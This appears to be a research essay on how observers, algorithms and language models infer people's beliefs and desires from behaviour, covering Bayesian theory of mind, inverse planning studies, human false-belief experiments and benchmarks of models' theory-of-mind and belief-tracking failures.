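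This is good evidence that improving a roughly correct model is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence against Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward function fitted best. They also knew where the landing site was, so they could measure how the players fell short of it. Someone watching the gym walker doesn't know her goal, and so can't measure how she falls short of it.

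In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality, in which people make random mistakes, damaged the inference far more than the simulated people's biases did. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and went to a poor reward because the better one was beyond that range. The observer concluded that she valued the two almost equally.

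A person may also have fewer options than the observer supposes. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will wrongly conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a mistake about a person's options leads the robot to pursue the opposite of what that person wants. If the gym walker has never heard of the short road, an observer who thinks she rejected it will overestimate how much she likes walking.

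### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

One proposal is to give the machine the shared theory of mind that people use to explain one another's behaviour. This is a good starting point for explaining people like oneself, but it is less reliable across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Someone also has to write the theory down or supply many examples of human judgements, and people find it much easier to use their theory of mind than to state it.

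An observer could also study people's errors in tasks where their goals are known. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game. By assuming some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the researchers could infer how he thought the direction of his serve affected his chances. The gym walker's friend could watch her on a morning when she is late for a class. If she still takes the long road, she probably isn't doing it for the exercise, although she may be wrong about the distances or following a habit.

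This is the most useful of the proposals when such a task is available, but it works only if the person makes the same error on tasks where the goal is unknown. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, found this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. "He wants only to win" is itself a normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

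The last approach is to state the assumptions openly, so that others can dispute them. A designer might assume that people are close to noisily rational and let the model adjust to systematic errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider a promising start. These assumptions would exclude the anti-greedy walker immediately. A designer might also make an assumption about how a person reaches her decisions. If the poker player used her cards to estimate her chance of winning, and called because that chance was high, she probably wanted the money. But to apply this to a real player, an observer would need to know which of her brain states represented the cards.

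### An alien observer

Armstrong has since told a story about how an intelligent observer could go badly wrong. An alien who comes to study humans assumes that they are sincere when they speak in public and with strong emotion, because her own species is. Humans seem to confirm this when they praise powerful people in public, mock them in private, and behave servilely, in line with the praise. If someone calmly takes her aside to explain her mistake, she discounts the explanation as private talk. If humans then stage an emotional public announcement, it sounds forced. She correctly concludes that such announcements are no more sincere than private talk, but because she already thinks private talk is insincere, she ignores the announcement too.

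The alien already assumes that humans share her own species' psychology, and that assumption caused her mistake. Tasks with known goals would help her more. One reader suggested that she find facts people had a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements were true. This would be good evidence of their honesty on matters of fact. But she would have to know what they wanted to know when they had a motive to lie, and she couldn't check their statements about their deepest wants against any independent record. If she wrote down her assumption about sincerity, humans could at least see where she had gone wrong, though she might still not believe them.

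Another reader objected that the alien is overconfident, and that someone so unfamiliar with humans should be too uncertain to act on her theory. Armstrong replied that she may predict human behaviour better than humans do, so whether she is overconfident depends on whether she has the right kind of philosophical uncertainty. The objection is right about how she should act. If she gave some probability to private speech being sincere, she could avoid doing anything that would be terrible if it were. But successful predictions give her no reason to consider that possibility, and she can't learn whether it is true just by considering it.

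## How does an algorithm compute beliefs from actions?

Once a designer has written down assumptions about how people see, plan and choose, a program can calculate beliefs from actions. For each combination of beliefs and desires a person might have, the program works out how likely she would be to act as she did. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is. Designers differ over what to fix in advance.

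### A student looks for lunch

The best-known method is Bayesian theory of mind, which Baker and colleagues developed to explain how people interpret each other. In their example, a hungry student is looking for lunch on a campus served by three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has parking for only two of them. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

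People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears, so they had to consider what he thought was behind the building, rather than just assume that people take the shortest path to what they want.

The algorithm models the student's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to represent the choices of someone who can't see everything that matters. The process specifies how the trucks could be arranged, which steps he can take, what he would see from each place, and the utility of each outcome. Each truck has a fixed utility for him, and each step subtracts a little. His belief is a probability for every arrangement, which he updates by Bayes' rule from whatever is in his line of sight. He plans the route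 with the highest expected utility.

This is enough to explain his walk. If he likes Mexican food enough and thinks the truck is probably round the corner, the expected gain outweighs the extra steps. When he sees the Lebanese truck, his probability that the Mexican one is there drops to zero. Korean food is then the best lunch available, so he goes back to the Korean truck.

To work backwards from the walk, the program uses Bayes' rule. For a single step, let B₀ be his belief before he looks, O what he sees, B₁ his belief afterwards, D his desires, S the situation and A his action. Then

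P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) is proportional to P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what he would see in that situation, how he would revise his belief, and how likely he would then be to act as he did. The program repeats this calculation at every step of a walk. Because the factors are separate, a designer who thinks people often overlook things in plain view could change only the factor for what the person sees.

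Baker and colleagues model the action factor with a form of noisy rationality called a softmax. Again, α controls how reliably he picks the better option. If he had two actions to choose from, one worth one unit more than the other, he would choose the better one 92% of the time at α = 2.5, the value that best fitted people's judgements in the first experiment, and 62% of the time at α = 0.5. At the lower value, an observer would learn less about him from his walk, because a detour could easily be a mistake.

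Suppose the observer knows that the student prefers Mexican food to Korean, but not whether he prefers it by a little or a lot, or whether he expected the Mexican truck to be there. That gives four combinations of belief and desire, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The likelihoods of his walk under each combination are invented for this example.

| Did he expect the Mexican truck? | How much does he prefer it? | Likelihood of the walk | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
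|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably there | A lot | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Probably there | A little | 0.3 | 0.075 | 21% |
| Probably not there | A lot | 0.3 | 0.075 | 21% |
| Probably not there | A little | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 3% |

The observer divides each product by their sum, 0.3625, to get the posteriors. Adding the posteriors in the top two rows gives a 76% probability that he expected the truck.

The observer can't tell from the walk which of the two combinations at 21% is right, because a good chance of a slightly better lunch justifies the detour exactly as well as a small chance of a much better one. The programmer's backup had the same ambiguity. Only the prior can separate them. If the observer knew that the Mexican truck usually came, and so thought the student twice as likely to expect it as not, the four posteriors would be about 63%, 24%, 12% and 2%. Of the two tied combinations, the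 one in which the student expects the truck would then be twice as likely as the other.

The table also shows why Baker and colleagues infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose a friend says that the student only slightly prefers Mexican food. The observer can then discard two rows, and the probability that the student expected the truck rises from 76% to 86%. This is because someone with a mild preference would seldom make the detour without a good chance of finding the truck.

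### How closely the model matches people

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 animations of such walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for his desires and 0.78 for his beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

In the second experiment, 176 people saw a person's path but not the food carts she was looking for, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew she liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one path, she can see the northern cart from the start. She walks until she can see the western one, then returns to the northern one without checking the east. Most people worked out the Afghan cart was in the west. If it had been in the north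 and open, she would have gone straight there, and if she hadn't found it in the west, she would have looked in the east. She must have found it closed and settled for the Burmese cart in the north. Over 19 paths, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's.

Baker and colleagues also tested "lesioned" models, each missing one part of the full model. One assumes that the person always knows where the food is, and another assumes that walking takes no effort. They also tested a simple motion heuristic that doesn't model beliefs or plans and uses only the places the person moves towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

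| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

It makes sense that both lesioned models fail on beliefs. A student who knew the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to go round the building. If walking took no effort, he might as well look wherever the truck was likely to be, so we could infer little from the detour about what he expected.

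The heuristic's score of 0.77 is more of a problem for the theory, because a weighted sum of the student's movements did practically as well as the full model on beliefs, which the method is meant to explain. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the heuristic's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it does much worse on desires and hidden carts. It also needed ten weights fitted to people's ratings in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. These are good reasons to think that people do more than track movement. But in the experiment with the hidden carts, where the full model has its clearest advantage, participants answered questions about the world and not directly about anyone's beliefs. So the evidence that people attribute beliefs the way the model describes is weaker than the correlations of 0.91 suggest.

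None of these numbers measures how often the model is right about what someone believes. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs, so Baker and colleagues compared the model with human judgements. They also chose α to fit those judgements, and left out five animations in which the student's movements didn't make sense for a rational person. The experiments show that the model predicts how people interpret a walk, but those interpretations could be wrong. Baker and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how rational others are. They think this is less of a problem when someone is walking to get food, since people probably plan such trips efficiently.

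The method reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the student cares only about lunch and the length of his walk, sees what is in front of him, and usually picks a sensible route. If he went round the building to take a phone call, the program would still calculate which truck he had hoped to find, because phone calls aren't among its hypotheses.

### Inferring how someone thinks the controls work

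A person can also be wrong about what her actions will do. Someone steering a robot arm may know where it is and where she wants it to go, but misjudge how far it will move when she pushes the lever. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer this kind of belief by watching people do tasks whose goals the observer already knows.

They assume that the user chooses actions by noisy rationality, where the value of action a in situation s is

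Q(s, a) = sum over next situations s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + β × V(s′)]

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the user gives to ending up in s′, R is her reward for that step, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and β is the discount factor. Inverse reinforcement learning usually sets T to the true probabilities and solves for R, but Reddy and colleagues supply R and solve for T. They do this by searching for the beliefs about the controls that would make the user's recorded actions most likely.

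With only one task, this search can give a useless answer. Suppose a user wants to move a cursor to the top left corner of a screen. Whatever she presses, the program can explain it by assuming she thinks every key sends the cursor straight to that corner. This explanation fails if she then has to reach the bottom right corner, because someone who thought every key led to the top left would have no reason to prefer one key to another. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect actions from several tasks. They can also require that she expect only outcomes that some key could really produce.

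The method was first tested on simulated users, whose beliefs were known because they were programmed in. One of these users had the arrow keys mixed up on a grid of 49 squares. The program inferred the mix-up more accurately as the number of target squares increased, and the mix-up was much easier to infer when it was the same everywhere on the grid. Another simulated user had no concept of inertia, so it didn't expect objects to keep moving after a push. The program correctly inferred this.

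Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that their play would have been closest to optimal in a slower game with weaker forces. To help them, it calculated where each key press would have sent the craft in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real one.

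With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is good evidence that the inferred physics is useful for helping people, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower than it was, since nobody knows what they believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time might play the same way, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model even if they know better. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably benefit most beginners whatever they believed.

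The method depends on knowing the goal. If a player was supposed to land but preferred hovering, it would infer strange beliefs about the thrusters. Reddy and colleagues also tested an algorithm that estimates rewards and beliefs about the controls together. It did better than chance but much worse than their method, as one would expect if behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how badly they plan.

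We could use their approach to learn how the programmer thinks pip works. She could install several packages in different environments, with an agreed result for each. If she always typed the same command, whichever environment she was supposed to change, she might believe that pip automatically switches environments when she does. But if she was only rushing through the exercise, the program could wrongly infer a false belief from her carelessness. The approach also assumes that her belief stays the same throughout, but a few failed installations might well teach her how pip works.

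### When the observer can't see what the person saw

A player of the lander game can see the whole screen, but people often act on partial or unclear information that an observer can't check. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) presents a method for these cases. It assumes that an agent does what is best according to its own model of a task, even if that model is wrong.

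The test case is a virtual reality task from neuroscience. A target called a firefly flashes on the ground and disappears. The agent has to steer to where the firefly was, relying on an imprecise sense of its own movement, and earns a reward for stopping close enough.

Suppose a person is using a joystick to reach a firefly 10 metres away. Each push moves her one metre, but she believes it moves her 1.25 metres. She will stop after eight pushes, two metres short, because she thinks she has travelled 8 × 1.25 = 10 metres. An observer who knows that she is trying to stop on the firefly can divide the 10 metres by her eight pushes to infer that she believes each push moves her 1.25 metres.

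She also becomes less sure of her position as she moves. In the simplest version of the task, where she gets no feedback, her belief after each push is

estimated position = previous estimate + g
uncertainty = previous uncertainty + σ²

where g is how far she thinks a push takes her, σ measures how unreliable she thinks her movements are, and the uncertainty is the variance of her estimate. Neither number has to match the real joystick.

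Daptardar and colleagues first train a neural network on a family of imagined agents with different values of g and σ, until it can give a nearly optimal action for any of them in any state of belief. They then take a recorded path and look for the values that make it most likely. For each candidate pair of values, the algorithm reconstructs what the agent would have believed at every moment and calculates how probable its actions were. Because the agent's exact sensations are unknown, the algorithm assumes the most likely sensation for each position. It then adjusts the values to make the path more probable, and repeats this until it can't improve them. The result is an estimate of the agent's internal model and of where it thought the firefly was at each moment.

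On simulated agents, the true values were almost always within the method's 95% confidence intervals, and the reconstructed beliefs closely matched the agents' actual ones. Unlike the food-truck experiments, this test compared inferred beliefs with true ones, but it was easy because every agent belonged to the family of models that the program was searching.

Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to a real animal's behaviour wouldn't show that the animal belonged to the family. They also note that inferring an agent's rewards and its internal model together generally has no unique solution unless the designer restricts the possibilities. In their two simulations, the unknown numbers concerned only the controls and the noise. Suppose the woman with the joystick knows exactly how far each push takes her, but stops early because her arm is tired. If the family contains no agents with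 tired arms, the program will wrongly infer that she overestimates that distance by 25%.

### Letting a language model choose the hypotheses

A designer can list everything that matters in a game, but an assistant may have to interpret situations as different as a lunch break and a Python error in the same day. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a suitable model of the person for each question.

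One story is about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor then makes a cappuccino with the milk in the pitcher. Does she believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?

AutoToM first has the language model list the events in order and propose the simplest model that might answer the question, using only the last event. The language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as Noor's belief, and discards the implausible ones. It also estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as how likely Noor would be to use the pitcher if she thought it held almond milk. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates. At first it gives oat and almond milk a probability of 0.5 each, because it has used only the last event, Noor making the cappuccino.

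To decide whether an answer is good enough, AutoToM calculates a score:

score = −uncertainty − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

The uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, the sum of −p × ln(p) over the possible answers. It is 0.693 for two equally likely answers. The program accepts only scores above −0.693, so it doesn't accept a tie. The program can add a variable for the person's goal, belief or observations, or for what she thinks someone else believes, and can look further back in the story. Once it considers that Noor poured the oat milk herself and didn't see the swap, the probability of oat milk rises to 0.9. The uncertainty falls to 0.325, and the program stops.

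Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about people's beliefs, goals and actions. It averaged 82% correct, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it used, and 74% for the best reasoning model tested. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be different now. AutoToM also judged desires and beliefs from written descriptions of Baker and colleagues' food-truck animations. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, close to the correlations for the original hand-built model. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to guess its partner's goal sped up the work by 28%, compared with 6% for a helper that picked a goal at random.

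These results show that a language model can replace much of the designer's work. But the score rewards AutoToM for being confident, whether or not its model of the person predicts her actions well. This works when each question has one right answer, as in the five tests, but is riskier when the evidence is balanced. After the programmer's first eight errors, an observer with no prior preference should assign equal probability to her two possible beliefs about the message. AutoToM would treat that correct answer as unsatisfactory and look for more variables or earlier events to consider. If the language model then misjudged a single probability in favour of one belief, the score would improve and the program might stop there. With three hidden variables, even a 70–30 split between the beliefs would be enough to make it stop.

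The method therefore assumes that the language model's suggestions include the true explanation and that the model's probabilities are roughly right. If the programmer is following a colleague's checklist but the language model never suggests this, AutoToM will confidently choose a wrong explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable.

Later systems change different parts of this procedure. *Who Knows What* (2026) compares AutoToM with a new system, PIP-ToM, using the same descriptions of events and the same two newer language models for both. This isolates how each system works out what a person could have perceived and how strongly the evidence supports an answer. AutoToM most needs improvement in judging the strength of evidence, because its score doesn't measure whether answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the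 time.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together but see it from different sides. For each thing the person might be trying to build, a language model predicts what she would do, given her view of the construction. It then compares these predictions with what she did. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan its actions and decide what to say. This method infers her goal but treats her view as known, so if she misread the construction, the robot could mistake her error for a different goal.

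A more radical proposal drops the assumption that people plan. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short Python programs that might produce a person's behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that fit her actions so far. One program could list the steps of the programmer's checklist, whereas methods that assume planning would have to invent a belief to explain each step. But such a program contains no beliefs, so an assistant meant to correct her mistakes would still have to find out what she believes.

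### A test with known false beliefs

Few studies compare inferred beliefs with the beliefs actually held when some of those are false. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, using simulated pedestrians on a map of 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Every place was open, but each pedestrian could wrongly believe that up to five were closed, and would then go to another place of the same kind.

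Researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 trips labelled with each pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences, then had it infer the beliefs behind unlabelled trips. The main clue was a change of habit, since a pedestrian who stopped going to a place they had often visited might think it had closed.

The network was right about 76% of the beliefs. A program that always answered "open" would have been right about at least 79%, because no pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed. Doering and colleagues therefore rely more on F1, a measure that combines the proportion of the network's reported false beliefs that pedestrians actually held with the proportion of pedestrians' false beliefs that the network found. Always answering "open" would score 0% and a perfect network would score 100%. Their network scored 33%, so it had learned something about false beliefs but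 still missed many or reported many that pedestrians didn't hold.

This happened under favourable conditions. The pedestrians' preferences never changed, so a change of habit was evidence about their beliefs. A real person may stop going to a café because she is bored with it, but a network trained this way could infer that she thinks it has closed. Doering and colleagues don't claim that beliefs can be identified from behaviour alone, and say they could check the network's answers only because they had created the pedestrians.

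They also trained a version of the network without the part that infers beliefs. It predicted where the pedestrians were going almost as accurately as the full network, to within one percentage point. In the full network, the F1 score for false beliefs peaked at 40% early in training, then fell as training put more weight on predicting destinations. The network's predictions improved while it got worse at recognising what the pedestrians were wrong about, so measuring only its predictions would have missed the decline.

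## What mistakes do people and language models make about others' beliefs?

Baker and colleagues tested their model against people's judgements, but people also make mistakes about each other's beliefs, and psychologists have measured these mistakes. Language models make some similar ones, often for different reasons.

### Adults and what their partner can't see

By the age of six, children can distinguish what they know from what somebody else knows. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued that even adults don't reliably use this ability to interpret what others do. In their game, a "director" told a participant how to move objects around a grid. The participant had hidden an object in a bag, and knew that the director didn't know what it was. Some instructions referred to an object that both could see but happened to describe the hidden one better.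 For example, the director might say "move the tape" when there was a cassette tape in the grid and a roll of sticky tape in the bag. The director could only mean the cassette, but participants often took such instructions to be about the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, where they thought the director had a false belief about what the bag contained.

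*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* defends the participants. Keysar and colleagues had scripted the crucial instructions, but in a replication with unscripted directors, people gave more informative ones, such as "the cassette tape". Listeners who are used to informative instructions don't need to think as much about what a speaker can't see. This is a good reason not to treat the game as a measure of how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation. But taking another person's perspective still seems to be hard work. In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, adults made more errors when interpreting instructions from the speaker's perspective than when applying an arbitrary rule.

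A second human error is the curse of knowledge, in which people let what they know affect their estimates of what others think. The best-known demonstration with false beliefs is Birch and Bloom's *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another box, then rearranges the boxes so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each of the four boxes. Some had read that the violin was now in the red box, and others only that it was in "another" box. Vicki knew neither fact, so both groups should have given the same answers. But those told that the violin was in the red box gave that box an average of 34%, compared with 23% in the other group. They also gave the blue box, where Vicki had left the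 violin, only 59%, compared with 71%. A third group, told that the violin was in a purple box that stood somewhere Vicki had no reason to look, gave the red box 19%.

Each of these groups had only about 50 people. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven versions of the experiment with about 3,000 people altogether. Averaged across the versions, people who knew the violin was in the red box gave that box about 26%, and people who knew only that the violin had moved gave it 21%. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations of the individual answers, less than half of Birch and Bloom's 0.47. The original experiment would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

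Even the smaller effect may not be entirely a curse of knowledge. In one of the seven experiments, an extra group read that Denise had rearranged the boxes, with no mention of her moving the violin. They gave the red box 29%, more than the 22% from people who knew the violin was in some other box. This group had no secret knowledge about the red box, so something else must have raised their estimate. Across all seven experiments, knowing the violin's location did not significantly change the rating of the blue box. Adults with time to think therefore seem to be misled only slightly by what they know. Judging by the director game, they have more trouble using someone else's perspective while they are busy doing something.

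### What a right answer leaves open

Researchers give language models written stories much like Vicki's. For example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Where will Bob look? A model that answers "the box" is right, but it may have learned from many similar stories that the answer is usually the place named before somebody left. It could then answer correctly without working out what Bob saw.

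A model that answers correctly may also have worked out only part of the situation. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly says that Bob thinks the ball is in the box, but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see Alice move the ball, so he should assume that she also thinks it is in the box. To test for such gaps, the researchers had models list all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model they tested in May 2026 reached an F1 score of 62%, and the models' main difficulty was deciding which facts each character knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, after the researchers had compared its annotations of 21 other stories with human ones. Some of the missing 38 points may therefore be reasonable disagreements about which beliefs were relevant.

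Models can also rely on a rule they have read. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly recognised such sentences as odd. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted them 53 percentage points more often if the speaker was reading the claim aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't asserting it. This looks like reasoning about what the speaker believes.

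Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker in a given state of mind could say and, separately, what state of mind could lie behind a given sentence. The answers were inconsistent, because models attributed the odd sentence to a kind of speaker who, according to their other answers, would never have said it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. They seem to have applied Moore's paradox as a remembered fact about sentences, which works well for a famous paradox but won't help with a colleague's unusual request.

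Wording may influence people too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models (which anyone can download), found that 34% were sensitive to what a character could know. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and people's bias was about as large as a typical model's. But people were more sensitive than the models to what John knew, so word patterns don't fully explain how people read these stories.

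More recent models handle changes to a story's details better, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), so their answers are less likely to come from simple memorisation. But this doesn't show that they would make the same inference when someone needs help and nobody asks about beliefs.

### Projecting one's own knowledge

An observer who projects treats its own knowledge as the other person's belief. The simplest test for this requires no inference, because the person states the belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. In the 2025 version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, was right 98.2% of the time when X was true and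 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who says he believes that people use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use. Zou says that ChatGPT won't acknowledge the belief and instead explains that it is a myth.

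Models released since May 2024 recognised 95% of false beliefs when asked what another person believed, but only 62.6% when the belief was the user's own. So they could distinguish a belief from a fact, but often failed to do so for the person they were talking to.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, argue convincingly that models misjudge users' false beliefs because they check whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. In August 2026 they reported tests of ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The models were right about only 25% of false beliefs when their written reasoning checked the facts, and 76% when it did not. Because that could have been a coincidence, they also varied the instructions. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false beliefs rose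 from 48% to 81% when the models were told not to check the facts, and fell to 37% when they were told to check.

The user's wording also mattered. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe" and 50 points lower after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". The five largest models did well when a user was 80% confident of a false claim, but scored 18 to 48 points lower when the user was 100% confident. An assistant with this fault would be least likely to acknowledge a user's mistaken belief when the user was surest of it.

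Qwen 3.5, released in 2026, still fails this test. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as Claude and GPT, and GPT-4o's score from 2024 is weak evidence of how its successors perform.

Projection is harder to avoid when the observer has to work out what someone else believes. In the household part of their October 2026 study, Yin and colleagues had models read the full story of two people moving around a house and say where each person thought various objects were. Sometimes the person's belief was up to date, sometimes it was out of date because the object had moved without her knowledge, and sometimes she had no idea where the object was. The table gives the percentage of each kind of case that the models got right.

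| Model | Person is up to date | Person's belief is out of date | Person has no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.9 | 94 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 88 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 64 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 40 | 46 |

Claude and Qwen did much worse whenever the right answer differed from what they had read about the house. When the researchers told Claude which locations each person had seen or heard about, its scores in the last two columns rose to 83% and 85%. Much of its trouble was therefore in working out who had learned what. Gemini's near-perfect results show that a current model can do the task.

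An average score can completely hide projection. Another part of the study looked at people's beliefs about calendars, most of which are true. Assuming that everyone's beliefs matched the true calendar would therefore have been right for 98.5% of the entries in one set of cases, but wrong about every outdated belief.

Some model errors that look like projection come from misperceiving what happened. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on what one character in a simulated home would know, given video from another character's point of view. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1% when the models received a perfect record of the physical events. The remaining errors included treating a character as certain when she should have been unsure.

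### Taking the request as the whole task

Ruan and colleagues found that 47% of coding instructions were incomplete or incorrect, based on experienced software engineers' reading of 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The engineers traced 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the programmer's limited view of the project, and another 17 to mistaken assumptions that came from the programmer's preferences, past experience or expertise. In all 47 cases, following the instruction literally would not have completed the task.

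The programmer had misunderstood the problem, but the agents still followed the instruction to the letter in 22 of 47 cases. In another 16, they asked a question, for example about an ambiguous detail, but accepted the programmer's mistaken idea of the problem. They recognised the real problem and acted on it in only nine cases (19.1%).

With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. Ruan and colleagues also chose only sessions of more than eight turns, which may have included more than the usual share of muddled requests, since clear ones can often be handled in two or three. The engineers could read the whole session before judging the first instruction, so the curse of knowledge may have made some gaps look more obvious than they were at the time. These limitations don't make it likely that agents usually notice such mistakes.

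The problem also occurs outside programming. *KWBench* (2026) tests models on 223 tasks from fields such as contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy and fraud analysis, without telling them what kind of problem each one is. In April 2026, the best of 16 models passed a little over a quarter of the tasks. Answers that failed outright still met about half of the less important criteria, so a user could easily mistake a polished answer to the wrong problem for a good one.

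To study the cause, Ruan and colleagues needed users whose beliefs they knew, so they had a language model invent some. For each of a set of existing tasks in software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences, it created a user with a false belief, a limited view of the situation and a request that followed from both. In one case, a Western cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. The language model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornflour to bind the mixture, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot that way.

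After GPT-5.2 rejected implausible cases, the finished test has 390 such cases, each with ten turns of simulated history. Language models also did most of the marking. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the criteria for each answer, and Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models being tested, applied them. When people marked a sample of 300, they agreed with Qwen3.8-27B about 85% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of the criteria for a good solution that four models met in 2026, averaged over the four subjects. For the first column, the researchers only asked for help. For the others, they also told the model to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution.

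| Model | Asked to help, no history | Told to infer the belief, no history | Same, 5 turns of history | Same, 10 turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 62 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 58 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 53 | 62 |

Telling the model to infer the user's belief added between 5 and 13 points, although the model received the same facts either way. Extra reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 26 when Ruan and colleagues told it to think step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs. So the models could often identify what was wrong with a request, but tended not to unless the prompt mentioned the user's beliefs.

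That conclusion needs some caution. The criteria required an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly, and a model that has just described the misconception is more likely to refute it. An answer that fixed the problem without explaining the misconception could lose marks. The instruction also gives the model a hint that the user's beliefs matter, and real users seldom give that hint when they are mistaken.

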